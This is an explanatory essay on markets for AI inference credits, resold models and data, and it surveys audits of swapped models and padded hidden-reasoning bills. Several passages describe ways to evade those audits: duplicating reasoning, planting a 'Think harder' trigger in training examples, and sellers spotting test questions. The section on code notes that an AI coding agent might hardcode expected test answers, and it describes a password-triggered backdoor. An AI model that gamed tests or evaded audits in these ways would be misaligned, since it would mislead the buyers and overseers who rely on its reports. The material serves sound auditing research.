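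When official prices change, a dollar balance buys more or fewer tokens, but a prepaid package of tokens stays the same size. Anthropic deducts usage according to a price list that it can update. If a model's price falls from $10 to $5 per million tokens, a $100 balance buys 20 million tokens instead of 10 million. Someone who paid $100 for a package of 10 million tokens still has 10 million, but a new customer could buy the same package for $50. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that resellers sell fixed numbers of tokens, fixed numbers of requests, and subscription accounts.

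When a provider retires a model, customers can spend a dollar balance on the model's successor, but a claim on tokens from the old model may become worthless. An operator that issued units redeemable for a million tokens from a named model would have to decide in advance what the units will buy after that model is retired.

Credits bought at full price are still worse to save than dollars, which gain just as much buying power when inference gets cheaper, never expire and can buy other things. Customers have little reason to buy credits long before using them, except to avoid running out mid-job. Expiry hardly affects arbitrage, though, because a request through a relay takes only seconds.

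### Are credits already money?

Lenhard calls AI tokens "a pseudo-currency", and Tech星球 calls them the most important currency in circulation in the age of large models. A good test of these claims is whether people who have no use for tokens accept them because they expect to pass them on, which is how a good becomes money in Kiyotaki and Wright's model.

By this test, credits are not yet money. Brokers trade credits they don't intend to use, but they buy and sell them for ordinary money, as a used-car dealer does with cars. According to Lenhard, startups have long swapped credits with each other. This is closer to using them as money, but it is probably still barter between companies that want to run different models. There is little sign of anyone paying a designer or landlord in inference credits.

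Credits also lack a common value. A dollar of credit costs anywhere from 2 to 70 cents, depending on the provider, the expiry date, where the credit came from and who is selling it. Buyers therefore have to investigate each seller, which ordinary money is supposed to make unnecessary. Relays do quote prices in yuan per dollar of official value, so the credit dollar serves as a unit for pricing, but only for inference.

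OpenAI's statement that credits are "not legal tender or currency" proves little about whether people can use them as money. Linden Lab refused to redeem Linden dollars, but people in Second Life still used them to buy clothes and land. However, Linden Lab let users pay each other, whereas one customer cannot transfer a credit to another, even inside the provider's own system. In the ECB's terms, credits are a one-way currency, which customers can buy with ordinary money but can convert back only unofficially.

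A sandbox operator could remove that obstacle by issuing transferable units, each good for $1 of inference at official prices. Every agent needs inference, so an agent that already had enough could still accept units, expecting other agents to take them later. The operator's ledger would record who owned them. Such units might become money inside the sandbox quite quickly.

Their value would then depend on what inference costs elsewhere. If agents could get equally good inference through a relay for 25 cents, they would have no reason to value a unit at a full dollar. A translation job worth 50 cents would cost about two units. If a provider then closed enough accounts to raise the relay's price to 50 cents, that job would cost one unit, as would anything else in the sandbox worth 50 cents.

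## Whether a buyer can check the inference it pays for

An agent that pays a relay 25 cents for $1 of inference receives text and a token count. The text may come from a cheaper model than the one the agent ordered, and the count may include tokens that no model produced. The buyer has to check the model and the count separately, because each check requires different evidence.

Text is poor evidence of which model wrote it. Almost any model can name the capital of France, and most models choose their words partly at random, so a good model sometimes gives a bad answer. Turning off the randomness doesn't help much. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this for 100 questions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. They attribute the mismatches to differences in software and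 in how chips round numbers. Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable, because one hidden line of instructions was usually enough to make models from other companies claim to be Meta's Llama.

If the extra tokens on a padded bill are ones the buyer never sees, the text is no evidence at all.

### An audit of three resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* traced 17 resellers through the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, it tested three popular ones, labelled A, E and H. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so there were 24 listings to check.

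The researchers' main test was fingerprinting, in which a program sends a fixed set of questions to a listing and finds the closest match to its answers in a library of known models. They also compared many answers from each reseller with the official service's to see whether they differed by more than chance, and gave the resellers and the official service the same exams.

Fingerprinting matched 11 of the 24 listings most closely to a model other than the one on sale. Comparing answers revealed a difference in 40 of 66 cases. The researchers then tested both methods on honest and dishonest sellers they had set up themselves. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged honest sellers in 3% of trials and missed 5% of swaps. Comparing answers wrongly flagged honest sellers in 5% of trials and missed 19% of swaps.

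Four of the 11 listings matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, so the 46% figure alone makes the resellers look worse than the detailed results do.

| Closest match, compared with the model on sale | Listings | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or newer | 4 | GPT-4o for GPT-4o mini; GPT-5 for GPT-5 mini; Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini 2.0 Flash (twice) |
| Earlier version | 1 | DeepSeek-V3 of March 2025 for DeepSeek-Chat |
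| Cheaper or weaker | 6 | GLM-4-9B for GPT-5 (twice); DeepSeek-Chat for DeepSeek-Reasoner (twice); Qwen2.5-7B for GPT-4o mini; Gemma 2 9B for DeepSeek-Chat |

Two of the six fingerprints that matched a cheaper model may well be wrong. They identified the supposed GPT-5 from A and E as GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large as GLM-4-9B, solved 3% of the same problems, so it is hard to believe that GLM-4-9B produced those scores.

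H's GPT-4o mini is a more convincing case because its AIME score fell sharply, as expected if Qwen2.5-7B was answering. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 43% and the real GPT-4o mini 45%, so a buyer who tested only with GPQA would have noticed almost no difference.

A listing can also pass the fingerprint test and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but it scored only about 37% on medical exam questions there, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. They could not confirm this or explain why the scores at three separate businesses were almost the same.

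These resellers charged far more than the relays that ask a few cents on the dollar. Reseller A charged the official price for GPT-5 and about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reseller H charged 9% above the official GPT-4o mini price for a model that looked like Qwen. Across the 24 listings, a higher price did not predict better accuracy, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

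The study also estimates what customers received for their money. At OpenAI's prices per token, the output of one GPT-5 test was worth $14.84 from OpenAI itself, $7.77 from H, $5.70 from A and $5.35 from E. A charged the official price, so its customers seem to have lost 62 cents on the dollar. The researchers call these figures descriptive and draw no conclusions from them, which is the right caution. H's GPT-5 passed the fingerprint test and its output was still worth only about half the official value, so swapped models alone can't explain the shortfall. The estimate also depends on the number of tokens, so a reseller that returned shorter answers and billed for fewer tokens would look just as bad.

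Other audits suggest the problem is wider than three resellers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) reports downgraded models and pricing discrepancies among ten commercial services that pass requests on to models. Wu and colleagues also found a higher failure rate for low-price relays, seven in ten compared with 46% here.

### Swaps that the tests miss

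A seller can save money by quantizing the model it promised, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. Cai and colleagues tested whether buyers could notice. Programs that learn each model's writing style could tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but did no better than guessing when one model was a quantized copy of the other. Exams were also little help, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.

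Comparing large numbers of answers detected some quantized copies of large models. A seller can evade this test by mixing answers from the quantized copy with answers from the original model. When only 20% of answers came from the quantized copy, the test flagged the seller about as often as it would flag an honest one. These mixtures combined two versions of the same model, so mixing in a much weaker model should be easier to detect.

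These swaps are hard to detect partly because they make little difference. A buyer who unknowingly gets a model that scores 77.8% instead of 78.2% loses little, at least on questions like those in the exam. A seller that recognises the test is a more serious danger, because it can keep a list of well-known exam and fingerprinting questions, send those to the real model and answer everything else with a far worse model. Buyers can respond by testing with their own past work, which won't be on the seller's list.

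The most sensitive software test uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token, which even quantization changes. But the buyer needs a copy of the real model for comparison, which rules out closed models, and the seller has to report the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's service reported them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic's didn't report any. The probabilities also vary somewhat with the chip and the software, so small differences are weak evidence.

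### How providers bill for hidden reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers usually hide this text or show only a summary, partly to stop competitors from training on it, but they charge for it at the same rate as the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an OpenAI bill for a question about a ship's speed. The answer took 326 tokens and the hidden reasoning took 2,624, so the customer paid for 2,950 output tokens and could read 11% of them.

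*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single test run of OpenAI's o3 model used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. If someone had added 10% to the token count, the customer would have had no obvious way to notice.

These papers simulate dishonest providers and do not document a real one overcharging. A large provider would risk its reputation for a few percent more revenue, and any employee who knew could expose it. A relay that may close next month has much less to lose, and it can change the token count before it bills the buyer.

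### Two attempts to count hidden tokens

CoIn, which Sun and colleagues built, lets an auditor check the count of hidden reasoning tokens without reading the reasoning. The provider turns each hidden token into a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the token and the passage around it. It then computes a hash of each list, a short code that changes if the list changes at all. It hashes these codes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one code is left, which it sends to the auditor.

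That final code commits the provider to the whole set. The auditor picks a few tokens at random and asks for their lists of numbers and the neighbouring codes on the path up to the final code. If these reproduce the final code, the tokens were in the set when the provider committed to it. The check is quick even for long reasoning, since a set of a million tokens needs only about 20 codes for each token checked.

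The provider could still have filled the set with junk. CoIn therefore uses two small neural networks to assess whether the sampled tokens fit their passage and whether the passage is relevant to the answer. In tests, CoIn caught padding 94.7% of the time on average when it was three times as long as the real reasoning, but 40% of the time when the padding was only 10%. Real reasoning includes dead ends, and the relevance check wrongly classified about 12% of genuine passages as unrelated to the answer.

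CoIn needs the provider's help with every audit, whereas PALACE, developed by Wang and colleagues, needs it only beforehand, when the provider supplies examples of questions, reasoning and answers. A small language model trained on these examples estimates the length of the reasoning from the question and answer alone. One version came within 33% of the true length for 88% of general questions, but for only 58% to 64% of questions in mathematics, programming and medicine.

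PALACE therefore can't detect a 20% overcharge on a single bill. It is more accurate on the total of many bills, because overestimates partly cancel underestimates. The same version's estimates of the total for each subject were off by 5% to 17%.

### How a provider could pass the audits

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Inflation* that both systems are easy to fool. They fooled CoIn by adding complete copies of the genuine reasoning to the set. Each copy was as relevant as the original, so CoIn accepted on average 1,469% more tokens than the model had used, which would raise an honest $100 bill for reasoning to $1,569.

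An auditor could stop this version by rejecting exact duplicates. But when Hoque and colleagues added a few tokens to make each copy unique, CoIn still accepted 687% more tokens than the model had used. A better defence is for the auditor to choose its relevance test only after the provider has committed to the set. This cut the pass rate for invented passages from 73% to at most 28%.

PALACE estimates the amount of reasoning from the answer, which the provider writes. When Hoque and colleagues had another model write longer versions of the answers, the estimate rose by 30%, which would let a provider bill for that much more reasoning. They also tampered with the training examples so that starting an answer with "Think harder" raised the estimate by 247%.

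Their third target was an auditor that can read all the reasoning. Counting tokens is still difficult, because a word can be one token or several shorter ones, and a provider could claim the longer split. The auditor estimates how many tokens each text should contain and combines the evidence from many requests. Hoque and colleagues added 10,000 tokens to every tenth bill and subtracted 41 from each of the others. Over 1,000 requests, this added a net 963,100 tokens, or 50.85%, without triggering the auditor's alarm.

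That result is less worrying than it sounds, because a buyer who checked each bill separately would notice the overcharge at once. The result implies an average honest bill of about 1,900 tokens, so the inflated bills would claim almost 12,000. At roughly four characters per token for English text, these bills would charge for more tokens than the text has characters. The attack works because this auditor lets small undercharges on some bills offset large overcharges on others.

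Hidden reasoning is harder to check. CoIn and PALACE both rely on evidence that the provider prepares, and a provider can run the audit privately before sending anything. Hoque and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs evidence that the provider does not control.

### A receipt for every call

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a billing system called TokenProv for agents that buy inference through a broker, such as a relay. The system has four parties, which are the user, the software that runs the agent, the broker and the provider.

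The user first signs an authorisation, such as one for two calls to a named model within a set budget. Each time a call passes from the agent's software to the broker, or from the broker to the provider, both sides sign a record of it. The provider then signs a receipt for the tokens and the charge. An auditor checks that every call the provider accepted has exactly one receipt, adds up the charges and compares the total with the user's bill.

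Matching receipts to calls one-to-one exposes fraud that checking each receipt separately would miss. Suppose a broker makes two genuine calls that cost $1 and $3, then replaces the $1 receipt with a second copy of the $3 one and bills the user $6. Each receipt is genuine and the sum is correct, but one call has two receipts and the other has none. In tests, TokenProv rejected all 1,600 fraudulent bills and records, although every signature was valid. A simpler system that checked each record alone accepted the first one in all 100 trials.

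A signed receipt shows only what the provider reported. To show that the count matches what the model did, the provider has to either run the model in protected hardware or save its records and produce a mathematical proof if someone audits the call. Du and colleagues prove that the complete design is secure under stated assumptions, but their speed tests timed only proofs that the bill's arithmetic was correct and that the bill belonged to the right request. The tests did not include proofs of the model's computation, which would take far more computing to produce.

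The measured overhead was small. Signing and record-keeping added 54 to 66 milliseconds to the customer's wait for each request, which involved eight calls. With one small model, a whole request took about 19 seconds. Postponing the proofs until an audit reduced the wait for them from 1.2 seconds to under 0.01 seconds, and auditing one request in ten required an average of 0.12 seconds of processing per request.

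Whether the auditor catches cheating also depends on who colludes. When the broker and provider colluded, the auditor caught all 500 attempts, because the agent's software had kept its own signed record. When the agent's software helped the broker hide calls, all 500 attempts passed. All 500 also passed when the provider joined in and all three gave matching false records. This matters in a sandbox, where one company may well supply the agent software, the broker and the models, so that all three signatures on an agent's receipts would come from that company.

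### Attestation, proof and re-running

In attestation, a sealed area of a chip signs a statement of which program and model it is running, so the buyer trusts the chip's maker instead of the seller. Cai and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model on one H100. Output per second fell by 15% with a single request but only 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy service runs. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure, about 20%. It also notes that the method needs particular Nvidia chips, while companies such as Google and Amazon run many models on their own chips.

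Cryptographic proofs do not need special chips, but proving every answer from a large model is still far too slow. Guo and colleagues avoid this by proving only a small random sample. If a seller cheats on 10% of requests and a proof exposes a false answer only 1% of the time, each audited request has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the seller, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it. That is a tiny share of the requests for a service that handles millions a day. The record-keeping slows the service by about 1%. The sample works only if the seller can't recognise the auditor's requests. The proof also checks the answer against a model that the seller registered in advance, so someone has to confirm that the seller registered the right one.

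A third party could also run the request again, an option that Hoque and colleagues mention but do not test. It could feed the recorded tokens through the model and check that the model could plausibly have produced each one, without generating a new answer. The official GPT-5 prices in *Real Money, Fake Models* are $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so if prices reflect costs, checking an answer this way would cost about an eighth as much as producing it. Anyone can do this with an open model, but the developer of a closed model would have to trust the third party with the model itself and its hidden reasoning.

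| Method | Extra cost | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of every request | 3–20% less output from the same chips | The chip maker, and whoever confirms which model file is the right one |
| Proof of every request | Far too slow for large models | That the provider registered the right model |
| Proof of a random sample | About 1% | The same, and that the seller can't spot the auditor's requests |
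| Re-running a random sample | Perhaps an eighth of the sampled requests' cost | The third party, with both the model and the customer's data |

The largest obstacle is probably that providers would have to cooperate. If Anthropic signed every answer, together with the prompt and the model's name, a relay could pass the signature on, and its customers could check the model without trusting the relay. This would remove one of the main reasons to pay the official price, so a provider that forbids resale has a motive not to offer signatures. A sandbox operator that runs open models on its own chips doesn't have this problem and could attest every answer its agents buy.

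### What verification does to the price band

In the earlier example of a round trip with credits and stablecoins, a trader lost 5% to fees and 10% to seizures. Six of the 24 listings in *Real Money, Fake Models* matched a cheaper or weaker model, so suppose that a quarter of what the trader buys is fake and that fakes are worthless. The trader keeps 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.75, or 64%, of the value. The inside price can rise to 1.56 times the outside price before arbitrage is profitable. A credit that costs $0.60 outside the sandbox could cost up to $0.94 in stablecoins inside it.

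Now suppose the trader fingerprints every seller first. If 25 of 100 sellers are fake and the test misses 5% of them, an average of 1.25 fake sellers pass. The test also wrongly rejects 3% of the 75 honest sellers, so an average of 72.75 honest ones pass. Fakes are then only 1.7% of the sellers that pass, and the band shrinks to 1.19. The test takes a few dozen requests, but *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends repeating it daily or every few thousand requests, because a seller can switch models later.

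| | Share of fakes among sellers used | Upper edge of the band | Highest inside price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 25% | 1.56 | $0.94 |
| Testing, but half the fake sellers recognise the test | 15% | 1.38 | $0.83 |
| Testing, and none recognise it | 1.7% | 1.19 | $0.71 |

The first row probably overstates the loss, because a weaker model can still do easy jobs. If a fake were worth half as much as the real thing, the band without testing would be 1.34.

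Padded bills widen the band only if the reseller does the padding. If a reseller added 50.85% to the token count, a dollar would buy about 66 cents' worth of inference. If the provider added the same percentage to everyone's bill, inference would cost more both inside and outside the sandbox, and the ratio between the two prices would stay the same.

Cheap verification could also raise the outside price. Relays sell at a discount partly because buyers can't tell good ones from bad ones, so a relay that could prove it was honest should be able to charge more. If that raised the outside price from $0.60 to $0.70, the highest inside price with reliable testing would be $0.83 instead of $0.71. Dishonest relays would have to cut their prices to find customers, so there would be two outside prices rather than the single one used in these examples.

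## Datasets and code

A trader who sells a dataset inside a sandbox still has it to sell outside, whereas a trader who sells an inference credit has one credit fewer. Economists call goods like datasets non-rival, because one party can use them without leaving less for others. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) gives the examples of medical records and driving data, which many firms can use at once. Programs are also non-rival, but the 2019 working-paper version classes a program as an idea, meaning a set of instructions for making something, and a million labelled photographs as data.

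### Why one copy can be enough

Suppose a publisher sells a dataset for $1,000 outside a sandbox, and a trader wants to supply it to 100 agents inside. Because the dataset is a file, the trader can buy one copy, duplicate it for about a cent each time, and break even at roughly $10 per agent. If the dataset were a good like corn, which can't be copied, the trader would have to buy 100 units for $100,000.

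Once a second trader has also spent $1,000 on a copy, both gain from any sale above a cent. They undercut each other until the price is close to a cent, and neither recovers the $1,000. Traders who foresee this may not buy the dataset at all. Jones and Tonetti ran into the same problem when they tried to model competing data resellers, who would want to "buy one unit and sell it an infinite number of times". They instead assumed a single reseller that makes no profit because of the threat of competition. In the example, that reseller would charge about $10.

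Customers can also become competitors. Arrow (1962) observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that any one buyer can destroy a seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost.

The price band for credits depends on the assumption that a trader buys one unit outside for every unit sold inside. Without that assumption, a file's inside price can fall to a tiny fraction of its outside price, and the gap may persist because nobody needs a second copy.

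Copies that leave the sandbox can do more damage. A small sandbox doesn't have enough corn or credits to flood the outside market, but it can supply all of a publisher's customers from one copy of a file. Caps on volume work well against price shocks in other goods, but they are nearly useless here because even a limit of one copy per day lets out enough.

Prices stay well above the cost of copying only while something keeps copies scarce, such as an enforceable licence, secrecy or the need for fresh data. Jones and Tonetti find that firms may hoard data because selling it could help a competitor replace them, so a retailer's agent might refuse to sell customer records however large the price gap becomes.

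### A file, a licence or a query

A data seller can hand over a file, grant a right to use it, or keep the file and answer questions about it.

| What the buyer gets | What the buyer can resell | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| A file | Any number of copies, unless law or contract deters it | Nothing, once copies circulate |
| A licence | The right to use the file, if the terms allow a transfer | The legal right |
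| Answers from a query service | The answers, and perhaps access through a relay | The rest of the data, and future updates |

A licence is worth paying for only if someone might enforce it. A large company will probably buy one even when it could get a free pirated copy of the file, but an anonymous agent may not. The same file can therefore have two prices in one sandbox, as inference does when some owners refuse to use relays.

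A transferable exclusive licence behaves much more like a physical good, because only one party can hold it at a time. Courts can impose a similar limit. The European Union's top court ruled in 2012 that the buyer of a perpetual software licence may resell it, but must make their own copy unusable.

A query service gives the seller more control, but its prices have to be consistent. Suppose a shop's sales figures for January and February cost $1 each, and the total for both months costs $3. Nobody will pay $3, because a buyer can get both monthly figures for $2 and add them up. To prevent this, an answer must cost no more than any set of other answers from which a buyer could work it out. *DaDaDa* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on query prices that meet this condition.

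The paper's own dataset covers 16,147 listings from nine data marketplaces. Of these, 30.5% showed a price above zero, about 42% were free, and the other 28% required buyers to negotiate. Among products with a price, subscriptions outnumbered one-off sales by about two to one, and one exchange in Zhejiang, China, had just over half of the one-off sales. This suggests that most sellers prefer to charge for continued access, though subscribers may still receive files they can copy. The listings don't show how much anyone bought, and a trader looking for price gaps couldn't compare products whose prices are hidden.

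### How quickly data go stale

A file doesn't decay, so its storability depends on how quickly its contents become outdated. Labelled photographs of skin cancers might help train diagnostic software for many years, while news of a merger may lose most of its value to traders within minutes. *DaDaDa* found that the most common update schedules were daily and never, so marketplaces seem to sell plenty of both short-lived and long-lasting data.

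Old records can also lose value because newer ones do the same job. Jones and Tonetti cite a study that found little evidence that keeping search engine logs longer made later searches much more accurate.

When information goes stale quickly, its seller is protected from slow resellers but not from fast agents. *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the news publisher Axios planned a feed for investment companies that would act on its reporting. If a piece of market news lost half its value every minute, a reseller who took five minutes to pass it on would be selling something worth 3% of the original, while an agent that passed it on in two seconds would be selling something worth 98%.

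The publisher's main protection against agents that resell its news is that they must keep subscribing to get new stories. If the publisher works out who is leaking, it can cancel their subscription. The seller of a large one-off dataset has no subscription to cancel after the first sale.

### What publishers charge AI companies

Licensing deals give some idea of what data costs outside a sandbox. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta will pay the newspaper publisher News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years. Another publisher, People Inc., describes its deal with Meta as "all-you-can-eat" access for a flat fee.

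These deals don't imply a price for one article. At 50 cents for a piece of data, as in Roberts's haggling example, $50 million would buy 100 million pieces a year. But once Meta has paid a flat fee, another article from the same publisher costs it nothing, so its agents would have no reason to buy that article inside a sandbox, while a startup's agent might pay 50 cents for it.

Axios's fee for its feed also varies with the customer's size and assets under management. A seller can charge a large fund more than a small one for the same information only if the small fund can't resell it to the large one. If such a feed leaked into a sandbox where both funds had agents, the seller would find it hard to maintain the price difference.

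Payment by use would give a sandbox a clearer outside price to follow. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a scheme in which payments depend on how much of the content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. Deals also seem to be shifting towards continuing use. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals, sees training becoming a smaller part of them. A company may need an archive only once to train a model, but it has to keep paying for news if the model answers questions about current events.

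### Arrow's paradox

A buyer can't tell what information is worth without seeing it. Arrow wrote that once the buyer has seen it, "he has in effect acquired it without cost". An agent could read a supplier list, decline to buy it, and then phone the suppliers.

Arrow noted that this would not be a problem if the seller kept enforceable rights over how the information was used. But the law can provide only part of that protection, because information is hard to define precisely and using it tends to reveal it. Buyers may instead pay the average value of similar information, which can drive the best data out of the market, as happens to good used cars in Akerlof's model.

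Free samples help buyers a little, though a seller can choose an unusually good one. *DaDaDa* reports that samples could be downloaded for only 255 of its 16,147 products. A buyer would learn more from a random sample, but even this doesn't work for information whose value lies in a single fact.

### Agents that read and then forget

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market for passages from 725 research papers. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget, and sellers' agents reply with whole passages and their prices. The buyer's agent reads the passages and pays for the ones it wants. The marketplace then erases the rest from the agent's memory, which wouldn't work with human buyers because people can't reliably forget what they have read.

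The researchers generated each question from a particular passage, so they knew which one contained the answer. They compared agents that could read passages before buying with agents that saw only the titles of papers and sections. Reading first made Llama 2 buy only the right passage 18% more often, compared with 17% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-3.5. Much of Llama 2's improvement came from no longer buying extra passages alongside the right one.

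Reading first also improved the final answers, as judged by GPT-4, whose judgments matched those of human judges about as often as the human judges agreed with each other. When agents didn't read first, their answers stopped improving once they had spent about $50 of the market's credits.

The agents still made poor purchases. When two passages contained the same information at the same price, GPT-3.5 often bought both unless the researchers first had it write out a debate about the purchase. These models are several generations old, so current ones would probably choose better. Even with newer models, the experiment couldn't show what price such a market would settle on, because Rahaman and colleagues set the prices from authors' citation counts and sellers could not change them.

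The marketplace also controlled the buyers' agents and made sure they forgot what they read. An agent running on its owner's computer could keep a copy of everything.

Even if an agent forgets everything it read, its decision whether to buy can leak information. Suppose an owner wants to know whether a supplier is about to go bankrupt and tells its agent to buy a report only if the answer is yes. If the agent returns without the report, the owner has learned for free that the supplier is not about to go bankrupt. This kind of leak matters less for a 50-page dataset than for a yes-or-no fact.

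*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the design so that an inspecting agent can buy information before it decides. For example, an agent considering a dataset could pay another seller for a report on errors in the dataset.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses the theoretical case where the seller could forget as well. The buyer would no longer have to worry about the seller selling the same secret to a competitor. If no other copies existed, the sale would move the information instead of copying it, so a non-rival good would trade like a rival one.

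### Secure hardware as a non-disclosure agreement

A seller has more reason to trust a buyer's agent not to keep information after a failed deal if the agent runs in secure hardware, a sealed area of a chip. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send agents into this hardware. The seller's agent reveals all the information to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the information to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise, it deletes the whole session.

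The paper presents a mathematical model, not an experiment. The seller could develop the invention alone and get a share a of its full value V. The buyer and seller bargain over the remaining (1 − a)V and split it equally, so the price is V(1 + a)/2. If an invention is worth $100,000 with the buyer's help and $40,000 without it, the price is $70,000 and each side gains $30,000. Without secure hardware, the seller in the model reveals nothing, because the buyer could take the idea without paying.

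Secure hardware can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among several hardware providers. Suppose k of them would have to collude to read it, each breach has a chance p of coming to light, and exposure costs each colluder a penalty C. The chance that no breach comes to light is (1 − p)^k, in which case each colluder gets V/k. Collusion doesn't pay as long as

V ≤ k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

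With three providers, a 10% chance of detecting each breach and a $1 million penalty, the hardware can protect a secret worth up to about $1.1 million. An intermediate line in the paper uses p^k, the chance of detecting every breach, which would put the limit at about $3,000. The final formula, shown here, makes more sense because detecting one breach should expose the group. If the invention is worth more than the limit, the seller in the model reveals only part of it.

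A seller could instead use cryptography to prove selected facts about an item without revealing it. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer has to know which facts to ask about. For example, a buyer who asks only whether the item can lift 10,000 pounds might end up with an elephant when they wanted a forklift.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether language models would reveal more when they had evidence that the setting was secure. In 2,000 runs, ten models acted as sellers of ten inventions. Another model scored how much each seller revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

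| What the seller's agent learned about its setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in secure hardware, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in secure hardware, and a check passed | 0.47 |
| It is in secure hardware, but a check failed | 0.09 |

A bare claim of security made the agents reveal about 50% more. A passed check added almost nothing on average, but its effect varied widely between models. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.57 to 0.16. Every model revealed less after a failed check.

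No run used real secure hardware, and the checks were simulated tool results. The sellers were replying to a single inquiry, so holding something back may have been sensible bargaining. Still, an agent that believes an unsupported claim of security is easy to cheat. An owner could avoid relying on the model's judgement by having an ordinary program check the hardware's signature before the agent receives the secret.

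None of this prevents resale, because after a successful deal the buyer has the information and can copy it. Secure hardware solves Arrow's paradox for the first sale, but the price can still collapse afterward unless the buyer agrees to use the data only inside the hardware.

### Estimating what a dataset adds to a model

Even a buyer that can read a dataset may not know how much it would improve a model. Researchers often measure this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It averages each dataset's contribution over every order in which the buyer could add the datasets.

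Suppose datasets A and B would each raise a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points alone, but by only 12 together because they overlap. Whichever is added first contributes 10 points and the other contributes 2, so each has a Shapley value of 6. But a buyer that already owns A should pay only for the 2 points that B would add. The same dataset can therefore be worth very different amounts to two agents in one sandbox, even if both evaluate it perfectly.

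An exact calculation has to consider every combination of datasets, and 20 datasets have over a million. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) explains that researchers usually sample random orders instead and can stop early because each addition matters less as the data grow.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, turn such estimates into prices. They train a small, simple classifier with and without each source, combine the results with other measures into a score between 0 and 1, and set

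price = base price per token × number of tokens × (1 + β × score),

where β controls how much quality matters. If β is 1, the best source costs at most twice as much per token as the worst.

The classifier's estimates ranked sources well in a preliminary test, but the test measured success with the same small classifier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that the method is self-consistent, and that its rankings may not hold for a large language model. One of the score's four measures often ranked sources in roughly the wrong order, yet it makes up 20% of the score by default.

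The formula also gives sellers a reason to pad their data. With β at 1, duplicating every document doubles the token count. Even if this lowered the score from 1 to 0, the price would stay the same, and if the score fell by less, the price would rise. A buyer should remove duplicates before counting tokens.

Someone has to train on a dataset to estimate its value, so valuation alone doesn't solve Arrow's information paradox, in which a buyer can't judge information without seeing it and has no reason to pay after seeing it. A buyer could do the training inside secure hardware and take out only the score, but this requires running many small training jobs before each purchase.

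### Code that a buyer can test

Code is easier to sell than data because a buyer can find out what a program does without seeing how it works. The seller can leave the program on a neutral machine, which runs the buyer's tests and reports how many the program passes. Checking a program's results also often takes much less work than writing the program. An agent may need hours to write a program that plans good delivery routes, but adding up the length of each route takes an instant.

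Even a test result can reveal useful information. Stephenson and colleagues note that confirming a controlled nuclear chain reaction during the Second World War would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. Similarly, an agent that learns that a much faster program exists may decide to write its own.

As with resold inference, a seller who knows the tests can cheat, here by storing the expected answers in the program. An AI coding agent might do this without its owner's knowledge if its training rewarded passing tests. The buyer can keep the tests secret and choose the inputs at random. A program that fails on a share q of all inputs passes n random tests with probability (1 − q)^n, so one that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests.

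Random tests are bad at catching deliberate sabotage. A program could behave perfectly until someone sends it a particular 20-character password, then hand over its user's files. No realistic number of random tests would include that password. A buyer might find the trap by reading the source code, but a seller who shows the code before payment faces Arrow's paradox again.

Accidental flaws can also survive for years in code that anyone can read. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. It had been in OpenSSL, one of the internet's most widely used encryption libraries, for about two years.

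A test also can't show who owns the code. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, and a federal appeals court applied that rule to a computer-generated picture in 2025. Code that an agent writes with little human input may therefore have no copyright, so the seller would have to rely on secrecy or contracts to stop buyers from copying it. The code might also reproduce a passage that someone else owns. A cautious company might pay more for the same program if the seller promises to cover the company's legal costs.

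### Proofs that anyone can check

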